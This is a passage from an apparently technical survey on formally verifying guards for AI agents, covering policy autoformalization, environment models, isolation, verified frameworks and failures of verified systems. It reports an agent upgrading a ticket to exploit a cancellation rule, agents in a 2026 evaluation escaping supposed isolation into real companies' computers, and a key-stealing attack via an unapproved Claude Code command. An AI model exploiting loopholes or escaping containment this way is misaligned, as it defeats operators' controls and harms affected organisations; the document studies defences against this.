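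A more recent result in the survey looks better but measures something different. GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 96.3 per cent at judging whether plans conformed to their specifications, where F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of real violations found. The model used formal descriptions of the plans, and nobody verified that they had the right meaning. A system can reach many correct verdicts through a faulty translation if the test cases don't depend on the fault. For example, Rules 1 and 2 give the same verdict on every order that the customer received on the day she placed it.

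An operator with a new policy also has no correct formal version to compare the translation with, since the translation would be unnecessary if one existed. The operator therefore has to rely on other checks, such as those used in two systems from 2026.

### A generator for Cedar policies

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a generator that writes policies in Cedar, the access-control language from AWS. It works as follows:

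1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, a list of the actions, fields and data types that a policy may mention. No language model takes part in this step.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro in the experiments, receives the schema, the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the written policy. It drafts a set of Cedar rules.
3. A "hard critic" made of ordinary software checks the draft. It looks for syntax errors, fields that are not in the schema, rules that can never have any effect and rules that contradict each other. It sends any errors back to the model, which gets up to three further attempts.
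4. A "soft critic" compares the meaning of the rules with the original text, using a list of scoring criteria. It consists of two calls to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first to judge the rules and the second to verify that judgement.
5. The generator revises its draft in response to both critics until the rules pass. A separate policy engine then enforces them while the agent runs.

The hard critic is reliable but can't detect a wrong meaning. It would accept all three refund rules, because each is well formed, uses real fields, doesn't contradict itself and has an effect. Only the soft critic could flag that the 30 days should run from delivery. But it is a language model that interprets the same ambiguous sentence as the generator, so the two may well make the same mistake. Mondl and colleagues call the resulting policies "formally verified", which covers the properties that the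 hard critic checks but not whether the policies agree with the text.

Mondl and colleagues tried the generator on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that read and update electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, but Hong and colleagues had written one with 88 rules and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the same text, then counted the recorded agent runs in which the engine would have blocked at least one action.

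The recordings included three sets of 300 runs on ordinary tasks, each set made with a different version of the tools. The Cedar rules blocked between 30 and 58 per cent of the runs, depending on the set. In the set that already had the handwritten rules in place, Hong and colleagues had counted no violations of their 23 rules, but Cedar blocked 167 of the 300 runs. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to their policy's wider coverage.

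Wider coverage is a plausible explanation, but the block rate doesn't measure whether the rules are right. Many of the tasks only involve looking things up, but in the ordinary runs where the agent tried to change a record, the engine blocked 253 of 259. Many of these blocks may be correct, since the written policy requires the user's explicit confirmation before every change. The runs were also recordings, so the agent couldn't ask for confirmation after a refusal, as a live agent could. Even so, a policy that banned all changes would have blocked all 259 and scored higher. Showing that the translation was accurate would require checking individual decisions against the written policy, including decisions to allow.

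The blocks come from both the written policy and the program code of Hong and colleagues' tools. To make the comparison with the handwritten rules fair, Mondl and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, convert additional checks from that code. They labelled each rule with its origin.

#### What became of the undefined words

Comments published with the rules explain how the vague parts of the hospital policy were made precise. One clause tells the agent to retrieve only the information it needs, and the corresponding formal rule forbids requests for more than 50 records at a time. According to the comments, legitimate requests in the recordings usually asked for 10 or fewer, so 50 left a comfortable margin. The limit may be sensible, but it restricts the size of a request regardless of need. The formal rule would therefore allow an agent to look up one record out of curiosity, even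 though the policy clause forbids it.

Another clause requires the user to confirm that someone has reviewed the patient's allergies before the agent prescribes a drug. The Cedar rule can check this only through a field called user_confirmed_allergy_check. A separate program sets that field to true when an earlier message from the user matches a pattern built from words such as "allergy", "checked", "reviewed" and "none". If one of these words is enough, a doctor who writes "I checked the address" would set the field to true without mentioning allergies. The Cedar rule translates the clause faithfully, and the error would be in the program that sets the field.

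A third rule covers urgent requests, which the policy allows only if the user has asked for urgency. An early version blocked them altogether, so it contradicted the policy even though its purpose was clear and its syntax was valid. The corrected version looks for words such as "urgent" or "hurry" in the user's messages.

Some clauses have no formal counterpart. The rule set omits instructions to summarise private data instead of copying it and to refuse to help identify anonymous patients, because Cedar cannot judge what the agent writes. The first rule permits every action and later rules forbid particular ones, so an action remains allowed if the translator omits the rule against it. If the policy engine crashes, however, the surrounding software blocks the agent.

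Rules that sound much the same in English, such as "only with confirmation" and "not without a request," can treat missing data differently depending on how someone phrased the formal version. The rule on confirming changes blocks the call unless the record shows a confirmation, so it also blocks the call when the record is missing. The rule on urgency blocks the call only if the record shows that the user did not ask for urgency, so it does not block the call when the record is missing.

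### Soteria and the clause-by-clause check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name, developed at Princeton University and the software company Snowflake. A language model first translates the written policy and the tool descriptions into formal rules. The researchers then inspect the result by hand, check that each policy clause has at least one formal rule, and write any that are missing. The check covers clauses about actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, as long as a guard can enforce them by looking at the sequence of tool calls. It doesn't cover clauses about what the agent tells a customer.

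The formal rules describe the whole history of tool calls, so they can express requirements about order. One clause in an airline's policy says that the agent must check that no part of a trip has been flown before cancelling it. The translation is:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

The formula requires that, for every cancellation c, an earlier check c′ of the same reservation returned "true". The guard evaluates this formula before each cancellation and blocks the call if it finds no such check. The symbol ≺ means only "earlier", so a check from the start of a long conversation counts even if the plane has since taken off. The written clause does not specify how recent the check must be either.

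He and colleagues applied this method to an airline, a shop and a collection of office and programming tasks, producing 24, 33 and 41 formal rules respectively. Each set took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the model's output. They then ran agents based on four language models on 207 tasks. Without a guard, or with one of three other kinds of guard, the share of tasks in which agents broke no rule was at most 93 per cent in every comparison. With Soteria, it was 100 per cent for every model.

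Those same formal rules defined what counted as a violation, so the evaluation would have recorded full compliance even if a formula had been too permissive. He and colleagues report that they corrected wrongly translated rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Their first manual pass had apparently missed some problems, even with only a few dozen rules to read.

Their published list contains a rule that still looks too permissive. It allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is in business class, or if the customer has insurance. Elsewhere in the same paper, a cancellation procedure accepts insurance only if the reason is health or weather. If a customer booked an insured economy ticket a week ago and wants to cancel because a meeting has moved, the rule allows the cancellation but the procedure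 does not. If the procedure reflects the airline's written policy, the rule is missing a condition that the guard could have enforced, because the agent gives the reason for cancelling as an argument of the tool call.

The clause-by-clause check is poorly suited to finding this error because it only tests whether each clause has a formal rule, and the clause on cancellations has one. A reviewer would have to check whether the rule includes each condition in the clause and connects them correctly with "and" and "or".

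The same rule has a loophole that even a word-for-word comparison would not reveal. In one of the unguarded runs, an agent upgraded a customer to business class before cancelling, which made the ticket eligible. He and colleagues describe this as a workaround that the policy does not permit. But the formula only requires an earlier lookup that shows a business-class ticket, so an agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and made the other required checks would satisfy it. The policy's writer presumably meant "business class" to cover people who bought such tickets to travel.

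### Explanations and examples for the reviewer

Most people who know what a policy should achieve have never learned to read formulas. Back-translation lets them check the formal rules in ordinary language. A program or language model translates each rule without looking at the original text, and the reviewer compares the translation with the original. For Rule 1, a good back-translation would be "The agent may give a refund if the customer placed the order at most 30 days ago, or if a manager approved a refund for this order." A manager who has always counted from the delivery date will probably notice that this rule counts from the order date.

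Back-translation works well for catching a wrong condition, but a missing one is harder to notice. Ciliberto and colleagues, whose travel contract required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, propose software assistants that would also search for cases that comply with the rules but look wrong. The back-translation of that contract would be "The agent must book a flight and a hotel", which sounds complete because readers assume that the two belong to the same trip. To remove that assumption, the assistant could present a flight that lands in Lisbon on 3 May and a hotel room in Porto from 10 June, and ask whether the client would accept this as fulfilling the contract.

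If C is the formal contract and x a possible set of bookings, a solver can find such a case by looking for an x that satisfies

C(x) and arrival(x) ≠ check_in(x)

A solver is a program that finds values that make a formula true or, if the formula is simple enough, proves that none exist. A reviewer can use one to search for a booking that the contract allows even though its dates don't match. If the solver proves that there is no such booking, the contract excludes mismatched dates in every case, which no number of examples could establish. A solver can also compare two translations by searching for a request that one allows and the other blocks. For Rules 1 and 2, it would find a request like the lamp example.

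Before the solver can look for mismatched dates, a person or a language model must recognize that they are possible and add the second condition to the query. A language model is probably good at anticipating such problems in travel, since it has read about many trips, but less so in one company's internal procedures. Without the second condition, the assistant can only show a selection of permitted cases, and most of them may look normal.

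The search is also limited to what the formal model can describe. If the model records a flight and a hotel but not their dates, every example will be "one flight, one hotel", and the reviewer will again imagine a sensible trip. An assistant that looks only for permitted cases misses rules that are too strict, such as the early hospital rule against urgent requests, so it must also show the reviewer requests that the policy blocks.

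When a language model does the back-translation, it may describe a faulty rule as if it were correct, because it tends to write the sentence that people would expect. A simple program that fills in fixed phrases avoids this, but its sentences are clumsier. Neither method helps when the name of a field is vague. "The agent may prescribe the drug if the user has confirmed the allergy check" accurately renders the hospital rule but doesn't show the word pattern behind it.

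Another way to find doubtful passages is to translate the same rule several times in different words. Armesto and Kolb propose a measure of how much a set of permitted actions changes when someone rewords the instructions. In a simple version for two wordings, let A and B be the sets of requests that the two resulting policies allow. Their stability is

1 − |A △ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A △ B contains the requests that exactly one policy allows and A ∪ B those that at least one allows. Suppose the first policy allows 60 of 100 sample requests, the second allows 70 and both allow 55. Then 20 requests are in dispute out of 75 that at least one policy allows, and the stability is 1 − 20/75, or about 0.73. The 20 disputed requests are good cases to show the reviewer. A stability of 1 would not prove that the translation is right, because both policies might allow 800 euros for the kettle.

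Armesto and Kolb also want the translator to mark a question as open instead of guessing. In their example of an agent that rebooks business trips, the formal description has a field for the meeting time and an instruction to ask if it is missing. Some translation tools already take a similar approach. Dantas and colleagues describe NL2Spec, a 2023 system that asks the user when a requirement is ambiguous.

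Ciliberto and colleagues have proposed their assistants but not tested them. They suggest that an evaluation should use contracts with known traps, where some outcomes comply with the rules but are plainly not what the parties wanted. Such a test should also involve people with authority over the rules. An engineer can see that Rules 1 and 2 conflict over the lamp, but only the person responsible for refunds can decide which date counts. Once she has decided, the shop should also correct its written policy so that the next translator doesn't face the same choice.

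## How descriptions of tools and environments go wrong

Suppose the shop decides to allow refunds within 30 days of delivery, and its formal rule matches that decision exactly. The guard relies on the courier's records for the delivery date. If the courier marks parcels as delivered when they leave the depot, the guard will refuse some refunds that the shop wants to give. The policy was translated correctly, but the environment model is wrong. Such a model can lack a fact that the decision depends on, misdescribe what a tool does, omit a way the agent can act, or describe a setting that has since changed.

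### Facts missing from the record

An employee asks an AI assistant to share everything in the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, set-up instructions and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the assistant shares all three. The sheet is a staffing plan that the personnel department had stored there temporarily, and only that department and managers may read it. Neither the sheet's name nor the folder listing indicates this. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) calls such an action a policy-invisible violation. It involves no attacker. The user asked for the action and it makes sense in the conversation, but no tool result shows the agent the restriction it breaks.

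Here the rule exists, but the agent lacks a fact it needs to apply it, whereas in the earlier duplicate invoice example nobody had written a rule against paying twice. Sometimes a single label would be enough, such as one listing a document's intended readers or noting that a lawyer no longer works for the company. Other cases depend on what the agent has already done. An agent may read an overview written for a partner company, then a confidential quarterly report, and then email the partner a summary of both. It was allowed to read each document, and only the combination makes the email a violation.

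Wu and Gong built a benchmark called PhantomPolicy with 60 cases in which an agent commits a violation if it simply does as asked, and 60 similar but harmless ones. The cases are set in an invented company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. Three of the contacts are named John Chen, and one of these is a lawyer who is no longer active. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ran all 120 cases, and human reviewers judged the 600 recorded runs. Each model committed between 54 and 59 violations on the 60 risky cases.

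Wu and Gong acknowledge that the models' instructions to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions probably raised these numbers. In a second round, the models also received the company's general rules, but still no facts about particular people and files. Violations fell from 286 to 122 in 300 risky runs. Knowing the rules evidently made some models more careful, but the effect was uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still committed 15 violations in 60 cases, and GPT-5.4 nano committed 51. A simple filter that searched outgoing text for sums of money and words such as "salary" caught only 40 per cent of the violations in the first round.

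Wu and Gong also built a guard, Sentinel, which has the facts that the agent lacks. It stores them in a graph, where people, documents and projects are points with labels, and lines between them stand for relations such as membership. When the agent asks to send, share or delete something, Sentinel works as follows:

1. It translates the tool call into changes to the graph. An email, for example, adds a line marked "data flows to" from every document that the agent has read in the session to the recipient.
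2. It applies these changes to a temporary copy of the graph.
3. It checks seven conditions on the copy, such as that every recipient is still active.
4. It blocks the call, asks the user or allows the call, depending on which conditions fail.

For most documents d and recipients r, one condition is scope(d) ≤ scope(r), where external < team < internal < restricted. In the summary example, the partner overview is exempt because its label lets partners read it. The quarterly report is internal and the recipient is external, so the condition fails and Sentinel blocks the email.

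Sentinel's decisions matched the reviewers' verdicts on the first round in 93 per cent of the runs. It raised 5 false alarms and missed 37 of 304 violations. Ten of the 37 were questions to the user, which Wu and Gong counted as misses. They attribute the errors mainly to conditions that did not anticipate every case, since the graph contained every fact Sentinel needed. For example, Sentinel detects confidential information a user has typed into the conversation only if the exact sum or percentage appears in the outgoing email.

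A real company's graph would have gaps. To see how much they matter, Wu and Gong removed people, documents and other entries at random, 50 times at each level, and measured the average share of violations that Sentinel still caught:

| Entries left in the graph | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 0% | 20% |

The top row is not comparable with the main test, where Sentinel missed some violations even with a complete graph. The 20 per cent in the bottom row comes from checks that depend on where the conversation started, not on any entry. Some facts mattered far more than others. Removing the single best-connected outside contact cut the share by 23 per cent, and erasing all scope labels cut it to 40 per cent. Sentinel did not block a harmless action at any level, so in this experiment missing facts only made it too permissive.

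Wu and Gong derive a general limit. If V is the set of violations, F(v) the set of facts needed to detect violation v, and Facts(W) the set of facts in the model W, the share that a guard can detect is at most

|{v ∈ V : F(v) ⊆ Facts(W)}| / |V|

A wrong or outdated fact counts as missing. The limit assumes the guard allows an action when it lacks a fact. A guard that blocked every unlabeled document could exceed the limit, but would also stop a lot of legitimate work. Wu and Gong argue that companies already hold the necessary data in their directories and document systems, so collecting it is an engineering problem. This is true of a contact's employment status, but less certain for the staffing plan, because someone in the personnel department would have had to label the file before leaving it in a shared folder.

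### Tools that do more than their description

In other cases, the guard has the right facts about people and files but a wrong description of a tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown internet addresses, but Anthropic had let one diagnostic command run without approval. That command also sent network traffic, which an attacker could use to steal secret keys from the user's computer.

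The policy against sending data to strangers was sensible, and the guard applied it to the commands its developers had recognised as risky. Let "sent" stand for everything that has left the computer. The developers had in effect modelled the diagnostic command as sent′ = sent, although the real command added something to "sent" each time it ran. If the guard's record comes from the model alone, it omits the data that this command sent, which is a failure of fidelity like the missing bank fee.

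Descriptions of shell commands are especially prone to such errors. The effects of pay(supplier, amount) can be described in one line, but those of a shell command can depend on its options, the files it finds, the computer's settings and other programs it starts. A person who classifies commands by name has to know all of this, but usually knows a command by its main purpose.

### Effects outside the guard's boundary

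Even a perfect description of every tool leaves out whatever the agent can do without the tools. The payment agent, for example, could use the accountant's logged-in browser to transfer 950 euros while the guard is carrying out an approved payment of 100 euros. The bank would then take 1,050 euros in total.

The author of the environment model might try to cover this by adding the browser transfer to the possible outcomes of pay. Ciliberto and colleagues show why a larger model can't always replace control over access. If the guard adds up only its own orders, "spent" is 100, which satisfies the policy. By adequacy, a record that satisfies the policy cannot be a valid description of an unsafe world:

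C(s) and not Safe(w′) ⟹ not ρ(w′, s)

The record is therefore no longer valid, and fidelity has failed. Listing more outcomes does not help, because the model D lists changes to the record, and the browser transfer did not change the record.

If the guard instead reads the total from the bank, the record changes to 1,050. The model must list this outcome to satisfy coverage, but listing it makes the payment inadmissible, because one of the listed outcomes would then break the policy. The agent could make such a transfer during any call, so the guard would have to refuse every call, and the agent could still use the browser between calls.

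Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add an isolation condition to the theorem on world safety. It treats as part of the agent every process that runs on its behalf, including programs that the agent has started, and it has three parts:

- Apart from the calls that the guard runs, nothing the agent does changes the world, the guard's record or the internal state of a running tool.
- A tool receives only the arguments of the call from the agent, and these stay fixed once the call begins.
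- What happens during a call depends only on the world, the record, the tool's internal state and those arguments.

A tool that reads its instructions from a file breaks the second part if the agent can edit the file while the tool is running.

Isolation makes it possible to analyse the tools without the agent. Let Ê with a superscript α describe what can happen during a call when agent α is present, and Ê with a dot what can happen when none of its processes runs. Under isolation,

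Êᵅ(w, s, w′, s′) ⟹ Ê•(w, s, w′, s′)

We can prove this by deleting the agent's steps from any course of events with the agent present. Those steps did not affect the world, the record or the tool, so the remaining events could have happened without them. Engineers can therefore establish coverage and fidelity once, with the agent switched off, and the result holds for any agent, including a more capable one installed later.

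The agent's isolation has to hold on the actual computers. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation in 2026 got around theirs through shared infrastructure. Isolating the agent also doesn't restrict anyone else, such as an employee with access to the same bank account. To prevent others from using the resource, the guard needs sole control of it, for instance through a separate account from which only the guard can pay. Isolation can also be stricter than necessary. The agent may keep direct access to a service if the models cover everything the agent could do there and all of it is safe.

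### Descriptions that go out of date

Some statements about the world become false as the world changes. "The hotel charges 80 euros" may be false a minute after the guard records it, whereas "the hotel quoted 80 euros at ten o'clock" stays true. The second statement is easier to keep faithful, but it may not be enough for the decision at hand. For example, a client who pays for a booked room wants the hotel to still be holding the room at the time of payment.

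Ciliberto and colleagues deal with this by recording an expiry time. For every recorded confirmation of booking b with expiry time d, the correspondence requires

Issued(b, d) and (now < d ⟹ Held(b))

The service issued the confirmation, and the hotel holds the room until the confirmation expires. After that, the record still correctly shows that the booking was confirmed, but it no longer implies that the hotel is holding a room. A digital signature can help to establish that the confirmation is genuine, but not that the hotel will honor it, since a genuine confirmation may later be cancelled.

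Delay adds a further difficulty because the guard may read the clock before d but start the payment after it. The guard therefore needs an upper limit on when the payment could begin. The agent's information can also go out of date while it works on its request. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock requires a proof to cover every state that could have arisen since the agent last looked, up to a fixed number of the guard's own intermediate steps, after which the request expires.

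Other events may happen during the call itself. While the agent is booking a hotel, a merchant may charge a card that the guard issued an hour ago. Each tool's description therefore has to include what can change while the tool is idle. Engineers who combine two tools must also check that each tool's description already allows everything that can happen when both are in use. Keeping separate records for the two tools doesn't ensure this, because a hotel deposit may use up the credit the payment tool relies on. If the guard's computer freezes for an hour during a call, the call's description must cover an hour of outside changes. A safer design uses permissions that lapse unless the guard renews them.

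Software updates can make a correct description wrong even if the agent and operator do nothing. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, mention a standard Linux command for measuring disk use that gained a one-letter option in a recent version. A description based on the older version would treat a command with this option as an error that has no effect. This option is harmless, but an operator who relies on descriptions of hundreds of commands has to reconsider them with every update.

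### A verified framework and its state machine

A machine-checked proof can leave several of these errors in place. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines of code. An agent framework is the software that turns a model's output into actions. In PocketFlow, a developer describes a workflow as a graph, and each point in the graph performs a step and selects which connection to follow next.

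The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the language model as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type "Action". The verifier has no other information about the procedure, so it must consider every value the procedure could return, a technique known as havoc. The PocketFlow version has four kinds of action, and its policy allows the agent to read files only in its workspace, use only tools on a list and take only a limited number of steps.

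The proof relates two state machines, an abstract one, M, that expresses the safety rules and a more detailed one, I, that describes how the framework operates. In each step, a machine in state s receives an action a, emits an event e such as "read this file", and moves to state s′. A refused action produces an event without any outside effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on such steps, in a version for each machine. The argument runs:

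1. Every step of M satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions it receives.
2. M and I start in matching states.
3. From matching states, M can answer any step of I with a step that has the same action, a matching event and a matching new state.
4. If a step of M satisfies its policy, so does the matching step of I.

By induction, every run of I has a matching run of M with the same actions, so every step of I satisfies the policy. The argument doesn't depend on the AI model's training or intentions, so the result applies equally to a hostile model and to one far more capable than today's.

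Moon and Varshney state that their result establishes safety relative to the state machine, "not relative to the running Python". Operators run a Python translation of the verified program, which Dafny generates. The result carries over to the Python program only if the translation is correct, the small piece of code that passes the model's choice to the program supplies a proper Action, and the agent has no other way to read a file or open a connection. Moon and Varshney call this last condition effect exclusivity, and it plays the same role as complete mediation. The state machine also leaves out simultaneous processes, timing and hardware faults. When they tested the Python program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted ones. This supports the match between the state machine and the Python program but doesn't prove it, and they advise operators to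 run the framework inside a sandbox as well.

Even the phrase "in its workspace" involves a modelling decision. The formal condition checks whether a file's path, as a string, begins with the workspace's path. If the workspace is /home/agent/work, the path /home/agent/workshop/salaries passes, although it leads to a different folder. A slash at the end of the workspace's path would exclude this case, but a link inside the workspace can still point to a file elsewhere. Unless other code works out where each path leads, the proof restricts only the path names the agent uses, and the agent may still reach files the operator wants to protect.

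The strength of the guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. Moon and Varshney point out that if one of them is "run any shell command", the proof still holds but protects very little, because safety then depends on what the command does.

#### A safety condition about an empty list

Writing such proofs by hand takes a lot of work, so Moon and Varshney had two Claude models produce most of the formal text. They were concerned that a model that had seen the program might write a specification that merely restated what the program did. In the normal mode, the model therefore formulates the safety conditions without access to the code. Three automatic checks follow:

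- The text must parse and have consistent types.
- The verifier must reject a version in which the proof has lost most of its content.
- The verifier must reject a version into which a language model has inserted a plausible error.

They tried this on two workflows in four runs. For comparison, the model could see the code in some of the runs. Every run passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof.

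One of the workflows answers questions from a collection of documents. Its sensitive action is opening a document, which the code permits only for documents on a list. The template that the models had to fill in contained fields for file paths and tool calls but none for documents. In the comparison mode, the model noticed the mismatch and left the field for tool calls unchanged at every step. The corresponding safety condition was

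for every j < |tool_calls|: tool_calls[j] ∈ allowed_tools

The list tool_calls was always empty, so the condition was true no matter which documents the agent opened, and Dafny correctly accepted it. The second and third checks did not reveal the problem because they damaged other parts of the proof. Those parts had real content, so the verifier correctly rejected the damaged versions.

In the normal mode, the model could not see that the field was a poor fit, so it recorded each opened document as a "tool call". This gave the condition something to test, though under a misleading name. Hiding the code helped here, but four runs are little evidence of how often it would. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list can become non-empty in some state the program can reach. This would have caught the empty list, but not a list with the wrong contents. They found the problem by comparing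 the two modes, whereas an operator who had made only the faulty run would have seen a complete proof and three passed checks.

### Learned models that predict an action's outcome

Instead of describing an environment by hand, developers can train a model to imitate it. A language world model receives the history of an agent's actions and what the agent has observed, together with a proposed action, and predicts the next observation. In the notation of Imgrund and colleagues,

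ôₜ₊₁ = M(o₁, …, oₜ; a₁, …, aₜ)

Here o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, a₁ to aₜ are the actions including the proposed one, and the hat marks a prediction. A program can simulate a whole plan without touching the real system by adding each prediction to the history, proposing another action and predicting again. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model that does this for seven kinds of environment, including web searches and terminal commands. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes related work in which agents consult a simulator to avoid short-sighted choices. A guard could use the same method and run an action only if the predicted outcome complies with the policy.

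A model of an environment predicts what the agent will observe, which may be only part of what happens. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change the computer without producing any informative output. A model may correctly predict the blank reply and still be wrong about which files remain. *GlobeBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark called EnvSimBench therefore scores the returned text and the change of state separately. EnvSimBench also revealed the opposite kind of error, in which the simulator blocked an action because it applied a restriction that does not exist in the real environment.

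A guard that follows the theorem on world safety also needs more than one prediction. It must know that every possible outcome satisfies the policy, and a single predicted outcome covers only one. Asking the model many times may produce more outcomes, but the dangerous one may still be missing. Imgrund and colleagues describe three obstacles that make this a serious problem for programs that an agent runs on a computer:

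- **Running time.** A method that predicted the running time of every program would also determine whether each program ever stops, which is impossible in general. Even for simple programs, the time depends on the processor, the network and whatever else the computer is doing. A program that looks quick may occupy the computer for hours, or miss a deadline on which its next step depends.
- **Randomness.** When two processes run side by side, their order can differ from one run to the next, and the result with it. A world model that returns one result gives no warning of the others.
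- **Missing local configuration.** Suppose a clean-up script deletes files in a folder whose location it takes from a setting. The setting usually exists on the servers that build software, so a world model may predict a harmless clean-up. On a computer without the setting, the script could delete system programs instead.

Better training can supply some of the missing knowledge, but Imgrund and colleagues regard running time and randomness as fundamental obstacles. In their tests, attackers could cause wrong predictions in up to 95 per cent of attempts for some kinds of error. A learned simulator can still help agents plan or let developers train them cheaply. But basing a guard's decisions on it would put a language model back into the trusted computing base, which the guard was supposed to prevent.

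### World models in Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plans for formal environment models cover far more than single tools. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against the specification relative to the world model. A guard with a policy and an environment model has much the same structure, but the proposal is also meant for physical systems such as aircraft, railways and power plants.

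*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending that approach, sets out the main objections to it. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics it quotes, argues that any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and that predictions require detailed data on the initial situation, which nobody will have. His example is the Perseverance spacecraft, whose guarantee covered the internal design of its onboard software. Nobody had proved that it would land safely on Mars or that a short circuit would not stop its computer.

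The essay concedes that a guarantee is always about a model but denies that the model has to be exact. A statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. The model can also leave probabilities open. Instead of a single probability distribution, it then contains a set 𝒫 of distributions, and the verifier shows, for example, that

P(unsafe) ≤ 0.01 for every P in 𝒫

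The guarantee holds if the true distribution is anywhere in the set. This caution is like assuming a bank fee of 10 per cent when the exact fee is unknown, and it largely answers the objection about initial data. A model can also leave out most of the detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber as three extra springs, and the robot still won matches against human players. The essay notes that nobody had proved a limit on this simplification's error, so it recommends a monitor that compares the system's behaviour with the model and switches to a more cautious controller if they diverge. Operators could also limit each guarantee to a short period and renew it only after another check.

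These replies are convincing when someone can state a limit that is both true and useful. A card provider can cap a charge, and an engineer can often bound a temperature. In an open setting, a limit that is certain to hold may be too broad for the verifier to approve any action. For example, any program an agent installs from the internet might contain an unknown security hole, so a cautious model would have to list a break-in among the possible outcomes of every installation, and the verifier would reject them all. To allow some installations, the model would have to distinguish safe programs from vulnerable ones, which security experts can't reliably do now. Messages to people pose a similar difficulty, because their effects depend on what the readers decide to do.

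The essay acknowledges that today's formally verified systems are simpler than the ones it discusses and take a lot of labour to build. It predicts that AI tools will reduce that labour and extend formal models to more complicated settings. Moon and Varshney used an early tool of this kind to verify PocketFlow. Dafny checked each of the tool's proofs, including the one about the empty list, in only a few seconds.

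## Systems that failed where their assumptions were false

Several verified systems have failed even though nobody found a mistake in their proofs. In the best-documented cases, the failures arose where the verified part relied on something outside the proof, such as a network, a disk or a published standard. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real companies' computers from test environments that their operators believed were isolated.

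### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs one service on several computers so that the service survives if one crashes. The computers must stay consistent even when messages arrive late, twice or not at all, and the protocols for this are hard to program correctly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs. One was IronFleet, whose developers used Dafny, as Moon and Varshney did for PocketFlow. The others, Verdi and Chapar, used the proof assistant Coq. All three were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

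The verified code in such a system reaches the network and the disk through a thin layer of ordinary code called the shim layer. The proof relies on an environment model that describes what this layer does.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code, specifications and documentation, listed what each system assumed, and worked out how each assumption might fail. They then ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and produced false error messages from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems. After more than eight months, they had found 16 bugs:

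| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server assumed that a client's request always arrived in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported a program as verified although the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |

Most of the shim-layer bugs were model gaps. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. Suppose one user stores "NA" in a field and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads the request and stores "Reply" in another field. If the network delivers the first packet again, the server writes "NA" over "Request", and a third user sees a reply to a request that has disappeared. Chapar's developers answered, correctly,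 that their guarantee holds if the network has the properties they had assumed, but the servers they had built did not provide those properties.

Verdi had a similar problem when reading from disk. After a crash, a server tried to open its latest saved copy of the data. If the operating system returned any error, even a temporary one such as too many open files, the server proceeded as if no copy existed. It could then answer requests as if nothing had happened before the crash.

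Another Verdi crash began in code generated from the verified part. When a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests tried to catch up, a function on the leading server called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. The proof did not cover memory limits.

The two specification bugs were requirement gaps. A client that receives no answer may resend its request, so a server needs to recognise the repeat, just as the payment agent needs to recognise a duplicate invoice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because the consistency property they had proved did not, as they understood it, include this guarantee. They added a comment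 to the code saying so. A programmer who read the property differently could still have built a faulty application on a correctly verified server.

The other specification bug was in a sample program for Chapar. After finding that a post existed, the program should have checked that the accompanying photo existed. Instead, it checked the post again, so the test always succeeded, much like Moon and Varshney's condition about an empty list.

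The tool bugs belong to neither gap, because the checking was faulty. IronFleet's software package contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. The build tool failed to detect the crash message, reported success and produced a program. After such a crash, it would have accepted any program, even one containing a false assertion. The bug was in a few lines that read the verifier's output, not in the code that checks proofs.

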